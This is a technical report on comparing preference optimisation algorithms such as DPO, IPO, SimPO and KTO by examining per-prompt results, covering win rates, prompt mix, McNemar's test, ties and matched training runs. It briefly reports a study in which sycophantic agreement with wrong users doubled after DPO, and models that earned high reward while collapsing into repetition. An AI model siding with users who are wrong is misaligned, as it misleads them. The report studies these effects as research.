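# Comparing preference optimisation algorithms by examining individual outputs

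## Preference optimisation and the scores used to compare algorithms

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one and less likely to write responses like the other. This happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. Comparisons are attractive as data because they are often easier to collect than expert answers, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out.

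Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known of many preference optimisation algorithms. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implements 51 training algorithms in one code base, including DPO and many of its variants. Papers usually rank such algorithms by an average score. This report examines the individual results behind that average, including the prompts on which two algorithms produce different results, what those prompts have in common, and whether the algorithm caused the difference.

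*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral trains its instruction-following models with SFT and finally a form of DPO. The reasoning models go through SFT, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general tasks, and finally DPO, because models that solve hard problems well often lag in ordinary conversation.

### Pairs, policy and reference model

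A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. Most papers write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, after "winning" and "losing".

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities and quickly becomes tiny. Researchers therefore usually work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A forty-token response might have a log-probability of −40.

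The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the frozen starting model, usually the SFT model, from which many algorithms discourage the policy from moving too far. The usual gauge of that movement is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

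The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ here denotes the average over responses sampled from the policy. Averaging again over prompts gives one number for the whole model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a prompt had only two possible responses and training moved the policy from the reference model's 50/50 split to 90/10, the divergence would be 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

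Published values do not always follow this definition exactly. When Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared their algorithm, SimPO, with DPO, they measured the divergence on the chosen responses in a held-out data set, not on fresh samples from the policy. In principle, a policy could diverge a lot on the responses it now generates but very little on those in the data set.

### From reward models to the DPO loss

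The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, the model writes pairs of answers, people mark the ones they prefer, and developers use these preferences to train a reward model, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

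In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps to raise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. This quantity is PPO's objective, meaning what the algorithm is built to raise or lower. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy can drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

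DPO aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a known result: the best possible policy under reward minus KL penalty is the reference model, reweighted by the reward. In logarithms, with $\pi^*$ for that best policy and $r(x,y)$ for the reward,

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives two terms: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the best policy's probability and the reference model's, and $\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let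 $\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which is positive when the policy makes the response likelier than the reference model does. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The average is over $\mathcal{D}$, the data set of preference pairs, and $\beta\rho(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls DPO and its relatives direct alignment algorithms. They train the policy on preference data with a single loss function.

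Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45, a gap of 5, while the reference model gives them −41 and −44, a gap of 3. The log-ratio difference is then 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the sigmoid of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 is about 0.55, and the loss is −ln 0.55, about 0.60. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the difference is 0 and every pair has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to a difference of −2, the loss would be about 0.80.

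The formula depends only on the difference. Policy log-probabilities of −43 and −48 would also give 0.60, even though the policy would then have made *both* responses less likely than they were at the start.

The formula also makes each pair's effect on the weights proportional to the sigmoid of the reversed difference, which here is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 0.45, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order therefore have the largest effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

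### IPO, SimPO and KTO

Write $h$ for the log-ratio difference $\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$, the 2 in the example. The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, objected that this defeats the purpose of the reference model: if one response wins every comparison in the data, the loss is lowest at an infinite $h$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives $h$ a finite target. A constant factor aside, the loss is

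$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty (some papers, Li's among them, write $\beta$ for it). With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5. The example pair, at $h=2$, has a loss of 9, and so does a pair at $h=8$ that has overshot.

The difference is clearest in a toy case from the same paper, with two possible responses, a 50/50 reference model and data in which the first response always wins. DPO ends with all the probability on the first response at any penalty strength, while IPO gives it a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.62 for $\tau=1$ and 0.99 for $\tau=0.1$. The paper's experiments used similar problems, with three or four possible responses, and tests on language models were left to later work.

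Meng and colleagues had a different complaint. A model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model involved, so a loss built on ratios to a reference model optimises something other than what drives generation. Their algorithm, SimPO (simple preference optimisation), drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, $a(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The loss is

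$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big)\Big].$$

$\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected response's. There is no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point, and they concede that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Here $\beta$ only scales the reward, so the values they recommend, between 2.0 and 2.5, are not comparable with the 0.1 in the DPO example.

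If the chosen response in the same invented pair has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.0 and −0.9, so the rejected response is likelier per token. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the input to the sigmoid is −1.2 and SimPO's loss is 1.46. From the same probabilities, DPO's implicit reward orders the pair correctly and SimPO's reward orders it incorrectly. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability.

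Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individual responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. Training raises the implicit reward of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones, relative to a baseline that reflects how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. An S-shaped curve weakens the effect of responses whose reward is already far from the baseline. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the design borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses.

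### Offline and online training

All of these losses are computed on responses, and it matters where the responses come from. Offline training, as in the original form of DPO, uses responses collected beforehand, often from other models. Online training, as in PPO, samples them from the policy during training.

Developers can use the DPO loss for either online or offline training, though. Liu and colleagues used it online. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the current policy, and a reward model estimated the probability that each was the better one. Any response that got stuck in an endless loop counted as the loser. Online data let this rule penalise a fault that the policy picked up halfway through training, whereas a fixed data set would contain no examples of it. They report that online training matched human preferences significantly better than offline training, but give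 no figures for the offline runs.

In some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues used an approach between offline and online training. They had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the best and the worst as a pair. They did this once, before training, so the data were offline but came from a model close to the policy.

### Win rates, accuracies and what they leave out

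To compare the resulting models, most papers use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge is the person or model that decides which of two responses is better. For a model $\pi$ and an opponent $\mu$,

$$\text{win rate}(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big],$$

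where $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ as a response to $x$. There are three averages in this formula: over prompts, over the responses the model might give, and over the responses the opponent might give. Benchmarks commonly draw one response per model and prompt. A model that would beat its opponent on some prompt six times out of ten then shows up as a plain win or a plain loss there, and only the average over many prompts smooths this out.

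Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call win rate the total preference for one policy over another. IPO's objective is the policy's win rate against the source of the training responses, minus a KL penalty. Theoretical work also identifies win rate as the only evaluation grounded in preference data.

The literature often uses two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline model and the judge. It also has a length-controlled version, meant to offset judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical prompts, with an older GPT-4 as the baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Both benchmarks compare each model with the baseline rather than with a competing algorithm's model, so the reader has to compare the results.

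Where a task has a checkable answer, accuracy replaces the win rate and no judge is necessary. Li used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test items, and counted exact matches with the correct answer. Put side by side, the figures from the two papers look like this (all in per cent; "1.5B" and "7B" are model sizes in billions of parameters):

| Algorithm | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, Llama-3-Instruct 8B (Meng and colleagues) | Arena-Hard win rate, same model (Meng and colleagues) | GSM8K accuracy, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (Li) | GSM8K accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B (Li) |
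|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.9 | 32.6 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 30.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 31.8 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 40.5 | 33.8 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Published comparisons usually take this form, with one number per algorithm and setting. SimPO leads in three columns and comes last by a wide margin in the fourth, and the reason can't be found in the table. Even the small gaps are hard to interpret. SimPO leads DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.6 points, equivalent to about 21 wins in 805 prompts. A reader can't tell from this whether SimPO's model is slightly better at everything or much better at one kind of request and worse at another.

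Finding out means going back to the individual responses to locate the prompts on which the two models' results differ, describe the difference in words somebody else could check, and then look for its cause, which is the hardest step. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates the work involved, though it compares stages of training rather than rival algorithms. In the 7B version of the open model OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with a user who is wrong) more than doubled after the DPO stage. When the researchers repeated that stage on separate parts of its data, using the same loss, pairs that a GPT model had judged led to a lower rate than pairs built with a fixed heuristic, so at least part of the effect came from the data rather than the loss.

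## How an average score hides where two algorithms differ

A win rate is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts the benchmark contains as well as on the two models. Suppose someone sorts the prompts into kinds, such as open-ended requests and factual questions. If $w_k$ is the share of prompts that belong to kind $k$, and $W_k$ is model A's win rate against model B on that kind, then A's overall win rate is

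$$W=\sum_k w_k W_k,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

The win rates $W_k$ depend on the models and the judge. The weights $w_k$ depend only on whoever assembled the benchmark.

### The mix of prompts

In an invented comparison of algorithms A and B on 1,000 prompts, half the prompts are open-ended, half are factual, and there are no ties. A wins on 65% of the open-ended prompts (325) and 35% of the factual ones (175). Its overall win rate is therefore 50%, which suggests that the two algorithms are equally good. If 80% of the prompts had been open-ended, the same two models would have given A a win rate of 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 35 = 59%, and A would look clearly better. With only 20% open-ended prompts, its win rate would be 41%. Each figure is correct for its mix of prompts, but none shows the 30-point gap between A's win rates on the two kinds of prompt.

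Something similar happened in a study by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Their method, PARED, infers one from expert responses (here written by GPT-5.1) and then trains the policy to raise it. They trained models to answer the same prompts differently for adults and for children, and a judge compared each result with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the instruction-following model that Qwen's developers had released. With 500 expert responses, two PARED runs came out almost level:

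| Starting point of the PARED run | Adult win rate (%) | Child win rate (%) | Pooled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 68.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| SFT model | 57.8 | 72.8 | 65.5 |

The two runs use the same algorithm from different starting points, but averaging their scores works the same way as it would for two different algorithms. If four fifths of the users were adults, the weighted averages would be about 67% and 61%, and the run from the Instruct model would be the obvious choice.

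Benchmarks do vary this much in their mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which a classifier labelled each question by subject, skill and cultural focus. The classifier got the subject right 87% of the time on a validation set. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena but more than half of those in MixEval and MMLU, although people use all three to summarise general ability.

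The same study tested 15 open-weight models and found that 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%) ranked in opposite orders on Science and on Art & Sports. Among pairs within five points of each other overall, the median gap in English was 1.24 points, but the average gap within a subject, ignoring its direction, had a median of 4.70 points. Some of that increase is noise, because gaps in opposite directions can't cancel when their signs are ignored. The researchers also repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 English questions under four different mixes. A model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points on average between mixes, more than SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

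These 15 models differ in size, developer and pretraining data, so the study can't show how often two preference algorithms applied to the same starting model would swap ranks. However, Li's rankings of such algorithms did reverse across model sizes and tasks.

### HARMONY, a single number for unevenness

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a warning figure to publish beside the average. Their measure, HARMONY, starts by clustering a benchmark's questions into $k$ groups on which a model's output probabilities look alike. Let $a_i$ be the model's accuracy on group $i$, $w_i$ the group's share of the questions and $\mu$ the overall accuracy. Each group receives a mass that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average, and HARMONY is the entropy of those masses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

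$$p_i=\frac{w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i.$$

The bandwidth $b$ grows with the spread of the group accuracies. $H$ is close to 1 when the mass is distributed evenly over the groups and close to 0 when nearly all of it is in one group.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, which usually raises HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted substantially on the medical benchmark PubMedQA. When they followed two OLMo 2 models through pretraining, HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily while accuracy changed only slightly. Training can therefore redistribute a model's successes without changing the average much.

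HARMONY is less useful for comparing two algorithms. In the invented case, A's win rates of 65% and 35% are both 15 points from the average, so the two equal groups receive equal mass and $H$ is 1, the best possible value. $H$ is 1 for any two groups of equal size, however far apart their results are. With the 80/20 mix, $H$ falls to 0.39, but a model with identical results on both kinds would only reach 0.72, because unequal group sizes also lower $H$. HARMONY also describes one model at a time, so two models with exactly opposite strengths can have the same value. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present it as a complement to results by group, and readers need those results to compare algorithms.

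### Discordant prompts and McNemar's test

Results by group require somebody to choose the groups. Matching the two models' results prompt by prompt requires no such choice. Suppose A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 prompts correctly. These are the two extremes consistent with that score (invented figures):

| | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 700 | 400 |
| Only A succeeds | 0 | 300 |
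| Only B succeeds | 0 | 300 |
| Neither succeeds | 300 | 0 |

In the first column, the models are interchangeable on this benchmark. In the second, they differ on 600 prompts, and a user who could pick the right model for each prompt would never get a wrong answer. The totals are the same in both columns, so an evaluator has to keep the result for every prompt to know which column describes the models.

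A discordant prompt is one on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If A alone succeeds on $b$ prompts and B alone on $c$, the difference in accuracy over $n$ prompts is $(b-c)/n$. The prompts on which both succeed or both fail cancel out. McNemar's test uses this. It starts from the assumption that a discordant prompt is equally likely to go to either model, like a coin toss, and measures how far the actual split is from even:

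$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When few prompts are discordant, it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly with a sign test.

Pairing the results by prompt can change the conclusion. Suppose A answers 720 prompts correctly and B 700. If A alone succeeds on 30 and B alone on 10, the statistic is 20²/40 = 10, and the lead is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.002). If A alone succeeds on 260 and B alone on 240, the lead is still 20 prompts, but the statistic is 20²/500 = 0.8 and the lead could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.37). A test that used only the two totals would give p ≈ 0.32 in both cases.

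Detecting a small advantage takes many prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many discordant prompts a one-sided sign test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. If the better model wins 75% of them, the test needs 23. At 60% it needs 153, and at 55% it needs 617. If a fifth of all prompts were discordant, getting 617 would take a benchmark of about 3,100 prompts, more than GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 have together.

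McNemar's test checks only whether the totals differ. With 300 discordant prompts on each side, the statistic is zero, even though the models' results differ on 600 prompts. An evaluator who suspects opposite strengths should therefore also run the test within each kind of prompt, preferably with kinds chosen before seeing the results. In the opening example, A's 325 wins and 175 losses on open-ended prompts give a statistic of 45. The factual prompts give 45 in the other direction, and all 1,000 prompts together give zero.

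### Two models 14 answers apart

Two models can have nearly the same average score and still differ on many items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small model derived from Microsoft's Phi-3 got 3,253 items right, and a 70B DeepSeek model got 3,239. Both were right on 2,167 items and both wrong on 1,436. Phi alone was right on 1,086 and DeepSeek alone on 1,072, so their results differed on 37% of the items. McNemar's statistic is 14²/2,158, or about 0.09, which gives no evidence that either model is better overall.

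To find out what such differences have in common, Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model (LSIRM). It places models and items on a shared two-dimensional map and estimates the log-odds that model $m$ gets item $i$ right:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert+\delta_{m,c_i}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength, $\beta_i$ is the easiness of the item, and the third term is the distance between the model and the item on the map. The researchers added the third term after noticing that items with the same correct answer clustered together. It captures whether a model does unusually well or badly when the correct answer is, say, "Yes" or "B". In one extreme case, a model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong on a yes/no task.

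Leaving the answer term out of the models' scores, with every other estimate unchanged, moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places. Nearly equal totals can therefore depend on very different habits, but the new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate evaluation of 17 models, in which each model chose among option labels, adding similar terms made the ranking agree less with one based on the full text of the options (the rank correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88).

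Phi and DeepSeek differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a preference algorithm. Another pair in the study is better matched. Both are Mistral 7B models that went through SFT and then preference optimisation, one with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and the other with R-DPO, a variant of DPO that penalises length. Their overall totals differed by 17 correct answers. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, they scored 109 and 113 out of 250, but the CPO model was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the R-DPO model was about 35 points better when it was C. Luo and colleagues selected this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. It also doesn't establish whether the loss function caused this one.

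### Ties

A judged comparison can also end in a tie, and evaluators treat ties in different ways. In the study by Wiliński and colleagues, the judge saw each pair of responses twice, in both orders. If its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie and left that comparison out of the win rate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a tie as half a win. The two conventions give different figures for the same Qwen results, from 400 prompts answered for each of the two audiences:

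| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (%) | Win rate with ties as half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 522 | 139 | 139 | 79.0 | 73.9 |
| DPO from the Instruct model | 214 | 242 | 344 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| DPO from the SFT model | 556 | 122 | 122 | 82.0 | 77.1 |

The opponent is the original Instruct model in every row. DPO's published score rose from 46.9% when training began from the Instruct model to 82.0% when it began from the SFT model. Most of that 35-point rise comes from the SFT stage, because the SFT model had already reached 79.0% before any DPO. DPO added three points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (75.7 to 81.9 for SFT alone, 78.9 to 84.7 with DPO). From the Instruct model, DPO's interval runs from 42.4 to 51.5, which includes an even result. Listing only the two DPO scores would make the rise look like an improvement in DPO itself.

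Dropping ties also means that each algorithm's score covers a different set of prompts. DPO's win rate is based on 456 comparisons when it starts from the Instruct model and 678 when it starts from the SFT model. Dropping ties can also change which of two methods scores higher. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, reinforcement learning on a language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from the Instruct model, had 236 wins, 109 losses and 455 ties. PARED from an SFT model had 352 wins, 218 losses and 230 ties. Without ties, the first method leads by 68.4% to 61.8%. If ties count as half a win, PARED leads by 58.4% to 57.9%. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate the score either way.

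### Shared opponents

None of the scores in that table comes from a direct comparison between two trained models. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also compare each model with a baseline, which leaves a wide range of possible head-to-head results. Suppose A beats the baseline on 600 of 1,000 prompts and B beats it on 500, with no ties. Both beat it on 400 prompts, only A does on 200, only B does on 100, and neither does on 300. If the judge is consistent, A's response must be better than B's on the 200 prompts where only A beat the baseline, and worse on the 100 where only B did. The baseline results don't determine which response is better on the other 700 prompts, so A's win rate against B could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

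The Bradley–Terry model fills this gap by assuming that each model has a single strength, so that A's log-odds of beating B are its log-odds of beating the baseline minus B's. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked such predictions on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo was evenly matched with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. In the overall win rates, they found no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But when they ranked 20 models using each of the 20 in turn as the baseline, only a fifth of the models kept the same position throughout.

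When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, its preferences on individual prompts were inconsistent in this way about 4% of the time for three models of clearly different quality and 8% of the time for three similar ones. This matters here because rival algorithms applied to the same starting model often produce models of similar quality.

Wiliński and colleagues caution that their win rates against the Instruct model do not establish head-to-head rankings, and two of their Gemma runs illustrate why. Both runs trained the same SFT model with PARED, but at different learning rates. They scored 61.8% and 61.5% against the Instruct model, and 65.9% and 62.2% against the SFT model. The intervals overlap, so the wider gap against the SFT model may be noise, but it would not be visible from the scores against the Instruct model alone.

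The choice of opponent also affects how many prompts are useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 models as the shared opponent on a 750-prompt version of Arena-Hard. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not separate the other models. Mid-strength opponents gave rankings closer to those from comparing every pair of models directly. The researchers recommend comparing three or fewer models directly, without a shared opponent. With two algorithms, this takes one comparison per prompt instead of two.

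## Making the training runs comparable

A direct comparison on the same prompts shows which of two models did better. It doesn't show that the algorithm was responsible, because each model also depends on the weights it started from, the training data and a long list of settings. In the study by Wiliński and colleagues, the starting model accounted for most of a 35-point change in DPO's win rate. Anyone who wants to credit a difference to the algorithm has to fix or match six things:

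| What to match | How to match it |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Begin every run from the same saved weights |
| Data | Use the same prompts and preference pairs; for online algorithms, the same prompts and number of sampled responses |
| Tuning effort | Give each algorithm the same number of trial runs, over ranges of settings that suit it |
| Seeds | Repeat each run with several seeds (the numbers that fix its random choices) |
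| Choice of checkpoint | Decide beforehand which saved version of the model to test, without looking at the test prompts |
| Decoding | Generate responses in the same way, with the same prompt format and length limit |

### Tuning effort

Researchers choose some settings before training begins, such as $\beta$ and the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Papers that introduce an algorithm often search for its best settings and then compare it with a baseline at default settings. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) tuned every algorithm they compared in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness data with DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. With each algorithm at its best settings, a reward model scored SimPO's response above DPO's on 51.1% of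 the prompts and below it on 47.5%.

Few developers can run such a search, which took roughly 86,000 GPU hours. The researchers therefore also compared the runs at the 75th percentile of each algorithm's results, where DPO won only 44.3% of its comparisons with SimPO. A developer with a large budget could treat the two algorithms as equals on this task, but one who can try only a few settings would probably do better with SimPO.

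In their hyperparameter search, Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO but 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a lucky result. If the algorithms were equally good, the settings made no difference, and scores varied only by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 24 SimPO runs would still beat the best of 5 DPO runs by about 1.6 points on average.

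Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave each algorithm the same computing budget. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on a 2B Gemma model. For each algorithm, they varied three settings and generally tried three values of each. A 7B Gemma model compared the best runs with the SFT model on 200 prompts. On summarisation, DPO and IPO both won 69% of the time. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO again won 69%, but IPO won only 51%. With 200 prompts, chance is unlikely to explain this 18-point gap between DPO and IPO, but it could easily explain why DPO was 6 points behind the leading algorithm on summarisation.

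Equal budgets don't guarantee that every algorithm gets settings that suit it. Most of the best runs in this study used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest value in the planned search, so a lower one might have worked better. The best settings also changed with the task and the reward. DPO's best run used a KL penalty weight of 0.05 in one of the three set-ups and 0.30 in the other two. Spangher and colleagues used an online form of DPO and left SimPO out, so their results can't show how DPO and SimPO compare.

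A compromise that takes less compute is to search in two stages. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, then tried four learning rates with each algorithm's two best settings. That makes 15 trials for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which is much closer to equal than 5 and 24.

### Checkpoints and decoding

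Choosing a checkpoint is also a form of tuning. If a researcher tests ten checkpoints of one model and only the last checkpoint of another, the first model has ten chances at a high score. Choosing on the test prompts inflates the score further, because some of the chosen checkpoint's lead over the others is luck on those prompts.

The metric a researcher uses to select checkpoints can also be misleading. Spangher and colleagues first filtered their runs by reward and by word overlap with reference summaries. They warn that some models received high rewards even though their responses had collapsed into repetition. One failure they print is a "summary" that repeats a single word fragment dozens of times. Reading a few responses from each selected checkpoint can quickly catch this.

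Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so a model should always give the same response to the same prompt. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a question with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, and training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1. Accuracy under sampling rises from 60% to 90%, but greedy decoding gives the right answer both before and after training. An algorithm that mainly makes a model's most likely responses even more likely will therefore appear to improve the model much more under sampling than under greedy decoding.

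Ahrabian and colleagues sampled responses and cut them off at 256 tokens, while Li used greedy decoding. Either choice is reasonable if every model in the comparison uses it.

### The OXRL study

Li designed the OXRL code base so that training runs could share everything except the loss. The March 2026 preprint covers about 240 runs on the instruction-following versions of Qwen 2.5, at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The main comparison is between eight algorithms: SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three forms of online reinforcement learning. All eight use the same optimiser, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a schedule of three epochs (passes through the training data). The preference pairs come from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems.

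Among the five methods that don't use reinforcement learning, SFT had the highest GSM8K score at 1.5B (54.4%) but the lowest at 7B (76.4%), while SimPO went from the lowest (38.7%) to the highest (85.8%). Li concludes that model size drives this reversal and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above that are trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

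LoRA is one of several things that changed along with model size. Li used it at 7B but trained all the weights in the smaller models. Li also ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3B and found differences of at most 1.6 points, which makes LoRA an unlikely explanation. There is no 7B run that trains all the weights, because Li's hardware couldn't handle one. The test prompts also included no worked examples before each question for the 0.5B models, but eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

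At every size, the comparison with SFT is also confounded because SFT and SimPO differ in their data as well as their loss. SFT used GSM8K's reference solutions, whereas the preference algorithms used pairs of model-written responses. The reference solutions may have taught the SFT model to write out its answers differently.

The checkpoints also differ in one comparison. Li reports that SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method that computes its loss token by token, beat the sentence-level GSPO by about 18 points at 1.5B, and treats this as evidence that the choice between token and sentence level matters. The GSPO score comes from a checkpoint saved after the first epoch, while the SGRPO score has no such note. Some of the gap may be due to GSPO's shorter training.

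### Strict and flexible answer matching

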